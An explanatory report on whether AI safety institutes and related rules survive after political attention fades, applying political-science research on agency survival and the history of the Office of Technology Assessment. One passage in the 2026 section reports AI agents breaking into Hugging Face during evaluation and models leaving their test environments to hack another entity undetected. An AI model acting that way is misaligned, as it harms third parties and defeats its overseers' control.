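# Do AI safety institutions last once political attention fades?

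## The question, and how attention to AI risk rose, fell and returned

AI safety institutions are the public offices, legal duties and international forums through which governments try to understand and limit the dangers of advanced AI. Most date from 2023 and 2024, the two years after ChatGPT came out. They deal mainly with frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Much of their work is pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before the developer releases it. Governments set these institutions up quickly, often without a statute, while worry about AI was unusually high. Political leaders' worry then eased, but it returned in 2026. Do these institutions win supporters who keep them running and focused on their original work, or do governments rename them, underfund them or give them other work once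 attention drops?

In November 2023 the United Kingdom and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 each removed "safety" from its institute's name. The British body became the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. By mid-2026 the British institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, published on their GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses found by the British testers and none found by the American ones. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November carried by ABC News, reports a wider funding gap, with CAISI receiving $10 million a year, about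 one-eighth of the British budget. The ratios differ at least partly because Transformer also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan as CAISI funding.

### What it means for an institution to last

Governments tend to create bodies like these during an attention window, a limited period in which a problem ranks high enough with leaders or the public to make new institutions possible. Salience is the weight people give an issue compared with others. Public salience is its weight with voters, and elite salience is its weight with ministers, legislators and senior officials, who can found a body, cut it or forget about it. Someone can tell a pollster that AI frightens them and still choose a candidate on rents and hospital waiting times, so a poll that asks only about fear doesn't measure public salience.

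An institution persists if it still exists and still does the task it was created to do. If it exists but no longer does that task, this is bare survival. One cause is hollowing out, in which the institution keeps its name and mandate but loses the staff, money, access or authority to carry out its mandate. For example, companies might stop giving a testing office access to their models. Another cause is redirection, in which the institution keeps its capacity but those in charge give it a different task or priority, so the same engineers might help exporters instead. Budgets and staff numbers usually reveal hollowing out, but they can look healthy after redirection, which can be detected only by examining the work the institution does.

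An institution's constituency is the groups that gain from it and would work to defend it, as pensioners would defend a state pension. Safety bodies have more trouble finding one. One reason, according to Leicht (2024) in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, a look back on two years of campaigning for AI safety rules, is that measures against future dangers require paperwork and reporting at once, while the benefits come later and make nobody's present life noticeably better. He thought institutes were easier to establish than rules because they give industry less reason to object.

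An institution can also gain defenders after it is created. Policy feedback is the effect of an adopted policy on the later politics of keeping, changing or repealing it. Where the feedback is favourable, an institution may become entrenched, meaning that law, money, habit or defenders have made it hard to remove or change.

### Five questions to ask of each institution

Terms like these are easy to apply loosely. Five questions tie them to evidence:

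1. What is its legal basis: a statute, an executive order, a ministerial decision or a voluntary agreement?
2. What money and staff does it have?
3. What task does it perform?
4. Who uses its work?
5. Who must listen to it?

A minister may rely on an institute's findings every week without being required to, and the next minister may stop. According to Transformer, nobody in the US government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. The British institute has no direct regulatory powers, yet its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

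A change of name alone does not settle any of the five, and changes of task have to be checked separately. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes the changes of task that came with the two renamings of 2025. The British institute announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and the American one was given the job of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of US technology. These changes do not show how much of the old work stopped. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer in 2026 that it was still testing frontier models and doing research as it had under the Biden administration. By November 2026 the US body had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and ABC News gave its annual allocation as the same modest $10 million.

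### The surge of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT shortly after Thanksgiving 2022. Within four months, 58% of US adults had heard of it, according to a poll that Kraus cites. By late May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive had testified before Congress and warned of human extinction. A search of the Nexis news database on 8 June 2023, described in a University of Nottingham blog post, found over 2,000 articles on AI and "existential risk", the risk of extinction or a comparable catastrophe. This single search gives a rough idea of the amount of coverage, but not of how it changed over time.

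The number of witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Also in 2023, leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies began the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of talks that produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, with provisions on testing models for biological threats.

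Public worry jumped at the same time. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) has the longest regular series. It shows that the share of US adults who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. But Pew's question covers everything from job loss to deepfakes. YouGov asked a narrower question in 2023, when it surveyed 20,810 US adults about the possibility that AI would end the human race. 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Two earlier questions in that poll, about AI overtaking human intelligence and about a pause in development, could have primed people to worry, but a second poll with modified wording gave much the same result, which makes priming a less likely explanation. When YouGov (2023) asked again that November, 43% were very or somewhat concerned.

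### 2024 and 2025: leaders moved on, the public did not

By December 2024 Leicht was writing about the window in the past tense. SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, had failed and left behind an organised opposition, and President Biden's executive order on AI was in danger. Techdirt's *2024* (2024), a retrospective by critics of AI alarm, also said that "AI panic" in the news had peaked and then fallen during the year. This was the critics' judgement rather than a count, and they had good reason to welcome a decline.

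The change in official language is easier to document. Kraus found that the word "safety" appears nowhere in the statement on AI that G7 leaders issued in June 2025, two years after the Hiroshima talks began. The statement focuses on prosperity, energy supply and adoption by small businesses. The AI Index timeline describes it as a commitment to coordinate on AI safety, but that is hard to reconcile with the absence of the word, and Kraus's close reading seems the better guide. He finds a similar shift at NATO, at the Munich Security Conference and in the European Commission's withdrawal of its AI liability directive. He also lists exceptions, including new state laws in the US and joint testing by several institutes. Some American legislators were paying more attention to AI risk even then. At a House committee hearing in June 2025, reported in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*,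 one member called artificial superintelligence one of "the largest existential threats that we face right now".

Interest in AI as a whole kept growing throughout this period. Mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose 21.3% between 2023 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) analysed about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments and found that attention to AI rose from 2023 to 2026. Of the speakers' proposals on AI and work, 55.2% were for investment and wider adoption and 21.8% for regulation and restriction. Governing parties favoured adoption more than opposition parties did. These proposals concern employment, so they bear only indirectly on catastrophic risk, but they suggest that a minister who spoke of AI policy in those years was more likely to mean promoting AI than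 restricting it.

In *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of companies' annual reports, the share mentioning AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. The reported risks are mostly to the firm itself, but they show that some people with influence were still thinking about what could go wrong.

The table sets the main series side by side, with a dash where there is no figure.

| Source | Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
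|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults more concerned than excited about AI | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| YouGov (2025) and earlier polls | US adults concerned that AI will end the human race | – | 46%, then 43% | – | 37% (March), 43% (June) | – |
| Stanford HAI | Witnesses at AI hearings in the US Congress | 18 | 131 | – | 102 | – |
| Stanford HAI | Mentions of AI in legislatures, 75 countries | – | 1,557 | 1,889 | – | – |

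Public concern about AI changed little after 2023. Concern about extinction in YouGov's polling dipped in early 2025 but recovered by June, and in the six months to June the share of Americans expecting AI to harm society rose from 34% to 47%. Concern eased for a time on one measure. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses' use of AI rose slowly for two years, reaching 31% in 2025, then fell to 27% in 2026. Pew's overall measure of concern stayed flat, but between 2023 and 2026 concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

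Congress remained interested in AI, since its AI hearings in 2025 still had more than five times as many witnesses as in 2022. But industry's share of witnesses rose from 13% in the Congress of 2017 and 2018 to 37% in the one that began in 2025, while academics' share fell from 26% to 15%. Company witnesses can also talk about AI's dangers.

So from 2023 to 2025, public concern about AI risk and leaders' priorities diverged. Leaders faced little political backlash, probably in part because few voters treated AI as a top issue, even if they feared it. In polling that The Argument, an online magazine, published by mid-2026, a quarter of voters thought AI could drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

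### The return in 2026

Interest in AI safety was growing in the British Parliament before the events that made headlines. MPs debated the subject on 10 December 2025 in Westminster Hall, where they can speak but not vote (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In January 2026 the House of Lords debated superintelligent AI, and the peer who opened the debate thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support (Westminster Brief).

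A series of incidents involving real models increased attention to AI risk. Concern about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos reached the White House, and in June the US Commerce Department used export controls to block Mythos and Fable. The administration also delayed the release of GPT-5.6 before approving it. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated the attack the following month. In a letter asking the Speaker of the House for hearings, Rep. Casar's office also cited three incidents in which Anthropic's models had left their testing environment to hack another entity, and noted that the company had failed to detect them for months. In September, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, ABC News reported.

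Polls from that September show how far public opinion had shifted. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The 73% is not directly comparable with YouGov's series because the pollsters asked different questions. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found that worry had grown after a week of public warnings.

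In the United States, liberals and conservatives were about equally worried in 2023 that AI could end humanity, but only liberals have become more worried since. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, against 29% of Republicans. If a constituency for safety institutions does form, it may now be mostly Democratic, which would leave those institutions vulnerable whenever Republicans govern.

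Attention to AI risk recovered faster among elites than among the public, and even at this point most Americans did not vote on AI. Days before the November midterm elections, Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) described an AP-NORC survey that placed the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, and a separate poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Concerns about land and electricity bills may therefore make AI an election issue sooner than fear of extinction does.

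The second attention window also puts a prediction of Leicht's to the test. In 2024 he called the institutes the main gain of the first window, because they could build up expertise and credibility for use when the next one opened. Whether they had any left to use by 2026 depends on what happened to each of them and to the rules and forums around them. In outline, with their starting dates, they are:

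- the UK AI Security Institute, originally the AI Safety Institute (November 2023)
- the US centre for testing AI models, originally the US AI Safety Institute (November 2023)
- US reporting duties for AI developers, under a federal executive order (October 2023) and later state laws such as California's SB 53 (September 2025)
- the EU's duties on providers of general-purpose AI models (applicable from August 2025)
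- the AI summits and the company commitments made at them (from November 2023)
- the international network of institutes (November 2024) and the International AI Safety Report (first full edition January 2025)

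## What political science says about which institutions last

Governments have often created public bodies in moments of alarm, and political scientists have followed many of them for decades. Most of this research covers American agencies and spending programmes, many of which are far larger than any AI institute and were set up by statute. It is still a useful guide to how often such bodies close, what tends to happen to those that stay open, and why only some attract defenders.

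### After the peak of attention

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle in American politics, with concern for the environment as his main example. At first a problem exists but few people notice it. An alarming discovery then brings wide attention and optimism that the government can solve it. People gradually learn what a solution would cost, interest declines, and in the last stage the issue gets only occasional attention. By then the government has often set up organisations to deal with the problem, and Downs thought these would usually outlast the public's interest. He therefore expected a problem that had been through the cycle to receive more attention and public effort than one the public had never noticed.

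Downs relied on his impressions of politics. To test them, Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, recorded every organisational change they could find in the official handbook of the US federal government, and counted 2,071 between March 1933 and July 1982. They sorted these into initiations, in which the government created a new organisation; terminations, in which it abolished one without replacing it; and successions, in which one or more new organisations replaced an old one and dealt with similar problems or people.

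Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Two-thirds of the changes in environmental organisations came in the 1970s, and most of those in defence came in the 1940s. The peaks also tended to follow public opinion. Gallup had been asking Americans since 1935 to name the country's most important problem, and 12 of the policy areas appeared in their answers. Organisational change peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of the 12, and a decade later in four. Social welfare was the only area where organisational change peaked first. A decade is a coarse unit, since an attention window may last only a year or two.

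Peters and Hogwood also found support for Downs's claim about the aftermath. In the five policy areas where they could compare the years before and after the peak decade, organisational activity was on average 66% higher afterwards. Some of this activity created new organisations rather than changing existing ones.

But the organisations founded at the peak often did not survive in their original form. In commerce, successions made up 38% of all changes in the 1930s, when the New Deal created many new bodies, and 76% in the 1940s. In agriculture, they reached 82% in the 1940s. Across all policy areas, the tables add up to 786 initiations and 973 successions, and the remaining 312 changes were terminations. The federal government replaced about three organisations for every one it abolished outright.

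Peters and Hogwood give four reasons why governments replace or abolish organisations after a burst of creating them. The problem may have gone away, as it did for some defence bodies after the Second World War. Governments that do a lot quickly make mistakes and later have to create something better. Sometimes they can develop a policy only by replacing the organisation that runs it. And new leaders may have new priorities. The same event can therefore mean that a government is fixing a mistake, giving a policy more importance or giving it less, and a count of events doesn't distinguish between these. It also doesn't show how many organisations carried on, because carrying on isn't counted as an event.

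### How a policy can create its own defenders

Downs's cycle does not explain why a government would keep funding the organisations it set up to deal with a problem after losing interest in that problem. The usual explanation is policy feedback. Pierson (1993) summarised the research on it in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, a review of four books, and his account can be set out as a sequence of steps.

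A policy begins by handing out resources, such as money, authority or regular access to decision-makers. Pierson describes these as "spoils" that give the recipients a reason to keep the policy going or enlarge it. In one of his examples, Congress made the pensions of American Civil War veterans more generous, and the veterans then organised and demanded further improvements.

Getting a policy's recipients to organise is hard because they benefit whether or not they join the campaign to save it, so many leave the campaigning to others. Organisations get round this by offering benefits that only members can get. AARP, the American lobby for older people, sold its members health insurance before the government provided any, and later sold them policies to fill the gaps in the public scheme. In Sweden, the government let trade unions run the unemployment funds, which gave workers a strong reason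 to join a union. In both cases, the design of public policy, or a gap in it, helped a lobby grow.

Meanwhile, people outside the lobby arrange their lives and businesses on the assumption that the policy will stay. After the Second World War, US housing and transport policies encouraged millions of people to settle in suburbs. By the time anyone wanted to change direction, on energy use or on school desegregation, the houses and roads were already there. This is lock-in, an idea that Pierson took from economic historians' work on technology. They had found it most likely under four conditions:

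- setting up is expensive, so it pays to stick with what exists
- people get better at using the thing the longer they have it
- each user gains when others use the same thing
- people choose what they expect others to choose

Pensions show how strong lock-in can be. In the American system, today's workers pay for today's pensioners. Had President Reagan moved to private savings, one generation would have had to pay twice, for their parents' retirement and their own, which ruled out any large privatisation. Britain had no mature scheme of this kind because Labour and Conservative governments had kept changing course in the 1960s and 1970s. Margaret Thatcher's government therefore faced a much smaller double payment and could shift pensions substantially towards private provision. The two countries differed in other ways too, but the double payment plausibly explains much of the difference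 in outcome.

Lock-in can preserve an institution without anyone lobbying for it. Pierson points out that lock-in tends to take an issue out of politics, because the alternatives no longer look realistic and nobody proposes them. So an institution with no visible defenders may still last, provided enough people would have to change what they do if it closed.

Feedback can also change the government itself. A department that runs a programme gains trained staff and routines, which affect what it can do in the next crisis. When the Great Depression came, Sweden could build on its experience of public works to create jobs, while Britain expanded the unemployment benefits it was already set up to pay. Pierson thought this kind of feedback was the least well established. He expected it mainly where a policy requires officials to do intrusive, complex work that calls for specialised skills. Testing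 frontier models fits that description.

This evidence shows what feedback can do, but shows little about how often it happens. Pierson acknowledged that the research consisted of persuasive illustrations and that nobody knew how common the effects were.

### When the defenders do not appear

Later work has been more pessimistic. Galvin and Thurston argue that policies do not always, "or even very often", generate their own political support. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, Patashnik and Zelizer cite a colleague's complaint that researchers had tended to pick cases where this feedback had occurred, and they set out to explain the cases where it had not. Two American reforms help show the difference between the two kinds of case.

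Until 1978, a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, protected US airlines from competition. When Congress deregulated the industry, it also passed a clause that closed the Board. Any airline that wanted its old protection back would have needed Congress to create a new agency. In *Reinventing Reform*, a review of Eric Patashnik's book on what happens to reforms after they pass, Kamarck writes that deregulation survived because it had destroyed the structure the old policy depended on.

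The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed tax breaks that benefited a few and used the money to lower rates for many. Policy experts admired it, but Congress kept its existing rules for passing tax bills and made no changes to campaign finance or budget procedure that might have protected the reform from lobbyists. Kamarck reports that by 2005 a presidential panel had counted more than 15,000 changes to the tax code since the Act, many of which hindered or reversed parts of it. In a lecture covered by Government Executive's *The Vulnerability of 'Reform'* (2010), Patashnik said that the Act had lowered rates for a time but had not created a strong enough constituency. The reform is usually said to have "unravelled". Mehrotra and Bayer also use that word, but add that later laws did not completely overturn the reforms.

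Both reforms benefited large groups, air travellers and ordinary taxpayers, whose members each gained too little to spend much time defending the policy. The reforms differed in whether opponents still had somewhere to lobby against them. Patashnik and Zelizer conclude that reforms of this kind last when they change institutions in favour of the general public, or when they give some group of providers enough of a stake to fight for them.

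A government that founds a new safety body is closer to the position of the tax reformers, because it adds an organisation but leaves the older departments, committees and lobbies in place. Supporters of airline deregulation also had the advantage of wanting to close an agency. Once an agency is gone, inertia helps keep it closed, whereas supporters of a new body have to keep it open year after year. The tax and airline cases suit the argument well, and a different pair might have supported it less clearly.

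Patashnik and Zelizer trace many failures to decisions made when a policy is created. One common mistake is to spread the benefits too thinly. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was meant to concentrate money on a dozen distressed cities, but by the time it passed, 227 congressional districts were eligible for the same total. No place received enough for people there to care about the programme, and within a few years the government merged it into another one.

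A long wait for benefits also puts a new programme at risk, but it can survive a weak start if a friendly majority is there to repair the design. Under the original Social Security law of 1935, workers would start paying a new tax in 1937, but nobody would draw a regular pension until 1942. Congress moved the first payments forward to 1940, widened the scheme, and strengthened it again in 1950. Social Security became one of the most secure programmes in American politics.

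Policies passed by close or partisan votes are also more exposed to later change. Research by Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan, summarised by Patashnik and Zelizer, found that the more legislators vote against a law, the more likely a later Congress is to amend it. It also found that laws passed when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency were more likely to keep their original form. An amendment may strengthen a law, so these results measure change rather than decline. Friendly leaders don't always protect a law either. George H. W. Bush was vice-president when the 1986 tax reform passed, but as president he pushed for new corporate tax breaks.

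Institutions created in response to a crisis are especially vulnerable once it passes, because opponents can argue that they are no longer needed. The Civilian Conservation Corps, founded in 1933 to give work to unemployed young people, had only short-term funding and administration. When the Second World War drew young people into the army and the factories, the Corps had no secure place in the government and few politicians saw any need for it. Patashnik and Zelizer expected a similar argument against the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial regulation law passed after the 2008 crash. If markets were booming ten years later, opponents could present the law as a response to an old emergency.

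### Opponents organise as well

Besides indifference, a policy can face a backlash that it provoked itself, as Patashnik notes in *Limiting Policy Backlash*. The political scientist David Vogel describes a well-known case from American business in the early 1970s, which Pierson also discusses. Earlier regulation had usually dealt with a single industry, but the new rules applied to many kinds of companies, which made their executives more aware of what they had in common. They formed or revived organisations that could lobby for business as a whole, such as the Business Roundtable.

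People can turn against a policy because they misunderstand it. In 1988 Congress passed an expansion of Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, and charged the richest among them up to $800 a year extra. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the full $800. Support collapsed even among poorer pensioners, who stood to gain most, and Congress repealed the law by large margins about a year later.

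Opponents can weaken an agency before it opens. Those who lack the votes to block it may still have enough to bargain for divided authority or slow procedures. Terry Moe, a political scientist, made the best-known version of this argument in 1989. He concluded that American public bureaucracy "is not designed to be effective", as quoted in Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes on his chapter. Patashnik and Zelizer agree that the losers in a legislative fight often get some of their preferences into the law. An agency's weakness may therefore result from compromises made to create it, and doesn't necessarily mean that politicians have since lost interest.

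An agency with little independence from politicians may struggle even if it has outside support. In the late 1960s the US housing department tried to act against residential segregation, with support from the courts and campaign groups. It had little such independence, and a backlash defeated the effort. The commission that dealt with employment discrimination had more autonomy and was more successful.

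### Change without repeal

A government can change what an institution does without abolishing it, which attracts less notice than a repeal. Political scientists distinguish several ways this happens.

Layering means putting new rules or bodies on top of old ones that remain in force. Congress did this with the tax reform of 1986, which it laid over procedures that continued to produce special tax breaks. Layering is often the only way to start something new, because nobody has to give anything up, but the older arrangements may gradually undermine the new one.

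In drift, the rules stay the same while the world around them changes. The US federal minimum wage reached $7.25 an hour in 2009. The law doesn't tie it to prices, so inflation reduces what it buys unless Congress raises it. A testing office would suffer from drift if its methods and computers stayed the same while models improved, even without budget cuts.

Conversion turns an existing organisation to a different purpose. Peters and Hogwood mention that the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and other public works, greatly changed its approach to the environment without significantly changing its structure. They cite this as a warning about their own method, which would not have detected the change. The Corps also shows that conversion can be an improvement. Redirecting an AI institute is conversion too, and whether it is good or bad depends on the old and new tasks.

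International organisations have a reputation for lingering on while doing little more than surviving. The political scientist Julia Gray calls those that keep operating without making progress on their mandates "zombies". Closing one requires agreement among its members, whereas a government that has lost interest can send a more junior official to the meetings.

### How often agencies and programmes end

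In 1976 Herbert Kaufman asked in the title of a book, *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* By the count usually quoted from it, 148 of 175 US federal agencies were still in existence after 50 years. This can be turned into a yearly risk. If the risk is the same every year, and *h* stands for the chance that an agency ends in a given year, then

(1 − *h*)^50 = 148/175 = 0.846

and *h* comes to about 0.0033. In other words, about one agency in 300 ended each year.

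That figure depends on counting renamed or merged agencies as survivors. Peters and Hogwood recorded 973 successions, in which a replacement took over, and 312 terminations, or about 3.1 successions for each termination. If replacement counts as death too, the risk is roughly 4.1 times as high, or 1.4% a year. At that rate, only half of Kaufman's agencies would have lasted 50 years in their original form.

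Patashnik and Zelizer report a third figure, from a study of federal spending programmes by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell. A programme had a 1% chance of ending in each of its first ten years, and the risk slowly fell after that. The table shows what each rate implies, with a dash where the rate doesn't hold for long enough.

| What counts as an ending | Yearly risk | Left after 10 years | Left after 50 years |
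|---|---|---|---|
| An agency disappears (Kaufman) | 0.3% | 97% | 85% |
| An agency disappears or a new one replaces it (rough estimate) | 1.4% | 87% | 50% |
| A spending programme ends (Berry, Burden and Howell) | 1% | 90% | – |

All of these rates are imprecise. Kaufman's comes from comparing the agencies that existed on two dates, so it misses the short-lived agencies that the government created and closed in between. The estimate for replacement combines two sets of organisations, and the data for the second cover the upheaval of the Second World War. It also treats each replacement as happening to a different organisation, although some go through several.

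Scholars also disagree about what has to survive for an institution to count as lasting. Kaufman thought that when an agency closed, its work usually moved to another part of the government, so public activities tended to continue indefinitely. By that standard, even 0.3% overstates how often they end. But Patashnik and Zelizer say that his finding led scholars to assume termination was rare, and that more recent research has found governments regularly changing and even eliminating policies. Berry, Burden and Howell's work also shows that a programme's risk of termination rises when a later Congress has a different partisan make-up from the one that created it.

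Averages like these are a poor guide to how long a new body without a statute will last. At 1.4% a year, the chance of replacement within two years is under 3%, but the British and American governments both renamed their institutes within that time. Even if the renamings count only as partial replacements, two out of two is far more than the averages would suggest.

### Predictions for a small advisory body

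The research leads to seven predictions about a small office that a minister or president sets up by decision rather than by statute, that gives non-binding advice, and that protects the general public from a harm that may never occur. The predictions also cover the rules and agreements that surround such an office.

1. Governments will rename, merge or redirect the body more often than they close it. Replacement was about three times as common as outright abolition among US federal organisations, and it is easier to defend in public. Most of the important changes will therefore be changes of task.

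2. The danger will be greatest in the early years and after a change of governing party. Spending programmes were most at risk in their first decade and when a differently composed Congress took over. A body with no statute is more exposed still, because a new minister can change its instructions without winning a vote.

3. Public worry alone will not protect it. Its beneficiaries are even more diffuse than air travellers, who at least know what they paid for a ticket. Its defenders, if it has any, will be organised groups with a specific use for it, such as security agencies that need its findings or companies that want an official test result to show their customers.

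4. Its task will move towards whichever organised group is prepared to support it. Defence ministries and exporters have staff whose job is to argue for their interests, while the possible victims of a future accident have none. This may rescue the body's budget at the expense of part of its original purpose. The word "security" in the British institute's new name could be an early sign of such a move.

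5. Agreements around which others have built something will outlast agreements that they have only signed. If companies have fitted outside testing into their release schedules, or other governments have adopted the same methods, then leaving has a cost. A voluntary promise that required no investment is easy to forget.

6. Binding duties give companies more reason to object than an institute does, as Leicht argued, but they will be harder to remove once they are law. Regulation across many industries brought American business together in the 1970s, and AI rules give developers a similar reason to cooperate. Where opponents lack the votes for repeal, they will seek delays and exemptions, much as lobbyists did after the 1986 tax reform.

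7. Leicht's hope for the institutes should hold for any body that keeps its specialists: it will be useful when attention returns, even if it has lost influence in the meantime. Sweden in the 1930s could build on its experience with public works because the people and routines were already in place. A body that has kept only its name will have to start again, probably in a hurry.

The third and fourth predictions allow for some luck. A very small office is easy to close, but closing it saves little money and may bring bad headlines, so a government might leave it alone for years without valuing its work. Feedback theory covers this kind of neglect less fully than it covers strong support or opposition.

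If an office with no statute and no organised users kept both its staff and its task under a hostile new government, that would be clear evidence against the second and third predictions. If a legislature repealed a binding duty soon after passing it, while voluntary promises held, that would count clearly against the fifth and sixth.

Survival to the end of 2026 is a much weaker test. If each body had a 1% risk of closing each year, about 97 in 100 would still exist after three years, whether or not anyone had come to depend on them.

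## Three earlier institutions that outlived or lost their moment

Three older institutions can help check these predictions, because enough time has passed to see what became of them. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised the US Congress on science and technology. The Nuclear Security Summits brought national leaders together to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major hacking incidents for the US government. Because all three stopped work, they can show how such institutions end but not how often this happens.

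| Question | Office of Technology Assessment | Nuclear Security Summits | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute, 1972 | Voluntary agreement between leaders | Executive order, 2021 |
| Money and staff | About $22 million a year and 190 people | None of their own | 20 standing members, with support and money from another agency |
| Task | Explain new technologies and the options for dealing with them | Win national commitments on nuclear security | Find the causes of serious cyber incidents |
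| Who used its work | Committees of Congress | Participating governments | Companies and federal agencies |
| Who had to listen | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

### The Office of Technology Assessment

During the 1960s, members of Congress complained that they had to judge expensive scientific programmes on the word of the scientists who had proposed them. Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to get its own advice. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history by the Congressional Research Service, which also advises Congress, describes how OTA worked. Committee chairs could ask for a study, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office. Federal departments had to supply any information OTA requested. Its reports set out options without recommending one, so that members of either party could use them.

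OTA began with a budget of $2 million in 1974. By March 1995 it had a budget of $21.97 million, employed 190 people and produced around 50 publications a year, according to *On the Edge* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics. Its last full budget was about $33 million in 2019 prices, more than three times what the US centre for testing AI models receives.

Congressional committees had requested all this work, but The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* noted that the office's reports only occasionally had a clear effect on what Congress did. Few people outside Congress had heard of the office.

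OTA's troubles began when Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994, promising to shrink the government. The following June, AIP (1995) reported that Senate leaders wanted to cut $200 million from Congress's own budget of $2.4 billion. OTA accounted for less than 1% of that budget, but closing it would provide 11% of the savings.

Members who used OTA's reports could also tell themselves that they would get something similar elsewhere. Ron Packard, the Republican in charge of the House bill, praised the office's "good, solid professionals" but argued that the Congressional Research Service, the National Academy of Sciences and Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) could do the same work. Jim Sasser, a Democratic senator, had passed on similar doubts from colleagues in 1979. Critics also found OTA slow. A full study could take 18 months or more, and by then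 Congress had often decided.

Some Republicans distrusted the office as well. In the 1980s OTA had cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a missile shield, and Senator Jesse Helms accused it of being obsessed with proving the plan wrong. Democrats had dominated Congress for most of OTA's existence, so the new Republican majority had little reason to think of the office as its own. The House elected in 1994 never formally appointed its six members of OTA's board.

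OTA had supporters in both parties. Its director, Roger Herdman, sought help from Senator Arlen Specter, a Republican, according to Sternberg's *OTA, Fighting For Its Life In Congress*. Another Republican, Representative Amo Houghton, proposed moving OTA's work into the Congressional Research Service with $15 million and 50 fewer jobs. The House probably voted for the transfer. A Senate committee report from the time and *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), a newsletter article from COSSA, an association of social scientists, both state that it did, although the research service's history records that Houghton's amendment failed. The Senate committee opposed the transfer because it thought it would harm the research service.

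On 20 July the Senate voted 54–45 to set aside a last amendment to save the office. The amendment would have survived that vote if five senators had switched sides. OTA was still finishing reports when Leary (1995) described its last days in the New York Times article *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*. OTA closed on 30 September.

The close vote suggests that OTA's users valued it, but not enough to give up something else for it. Losing it meant worse advice on some future decision, which hardly any voter would notice.

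Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so reopening OTA would take only money and new appointments to its board. Supporters have tried repeatedly:

- In 2010 Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, sought a modest restart with the backing of about 100 groups. Common Dreams' *Time for OTA* (2010) reports that Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a fellow Democrat, resisted.
- The House rejected another attempt by Holt, an amendment worth $2.5 million, by 248 votes to 164. Nearly all the opponents were Republicans, according to io9's *A Key Reason Why U.S. Politicians Don't Understand Science*.
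- In 2019 the House approved $6 million, but the final spending law left it out.
- In May 2025, 34 House Democrats supported a request for the same amount, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025).

Congress later revived technology assessment through GAO. In 2001 it told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial, which produced a report on using biometrics, such as fingerprints, at the border. Congress provided more money in some years and none in others. In 2019 GAO, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, opened a science and technology office at Congress's request and planned to expand it from 49 staff to as many as 140.

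GAO published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020. OTA produced about 750 documents in 23 years, although many were shorter papers. Experts disagree about whether GAO's work is as good as OTA's, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die*.

Kaufman would have expected this outcome, though the move took seven years and greatly reduced the output. No statute assigns the work to GAO. Congress gives its instructions in the reports that accompany spending bills. OTA lost its funding even though it had a statute. GAO's programme is probably safer because it belongs to an organisation that Congress also needs to audit the government.

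OTA's history therefore suggests that a statute alone may not be enough to protect an AI institute. The 1972 Act defined the office's powers, but Congress decided each year whether to fund it, and OTA had no defender determined enough to keep that funding. The AI institutes are also small, expert and advisory, but OTA was barred by law from running laboratories and mostly analysed what others had discovered. An institute that tests unreleased models learns things that few people outside the developer know, which makes its work harder to dismiss as duplication. This advantage could shrink if private evaluators such as METR get similar access, because a minister looking for savings could then make Packard's argument.

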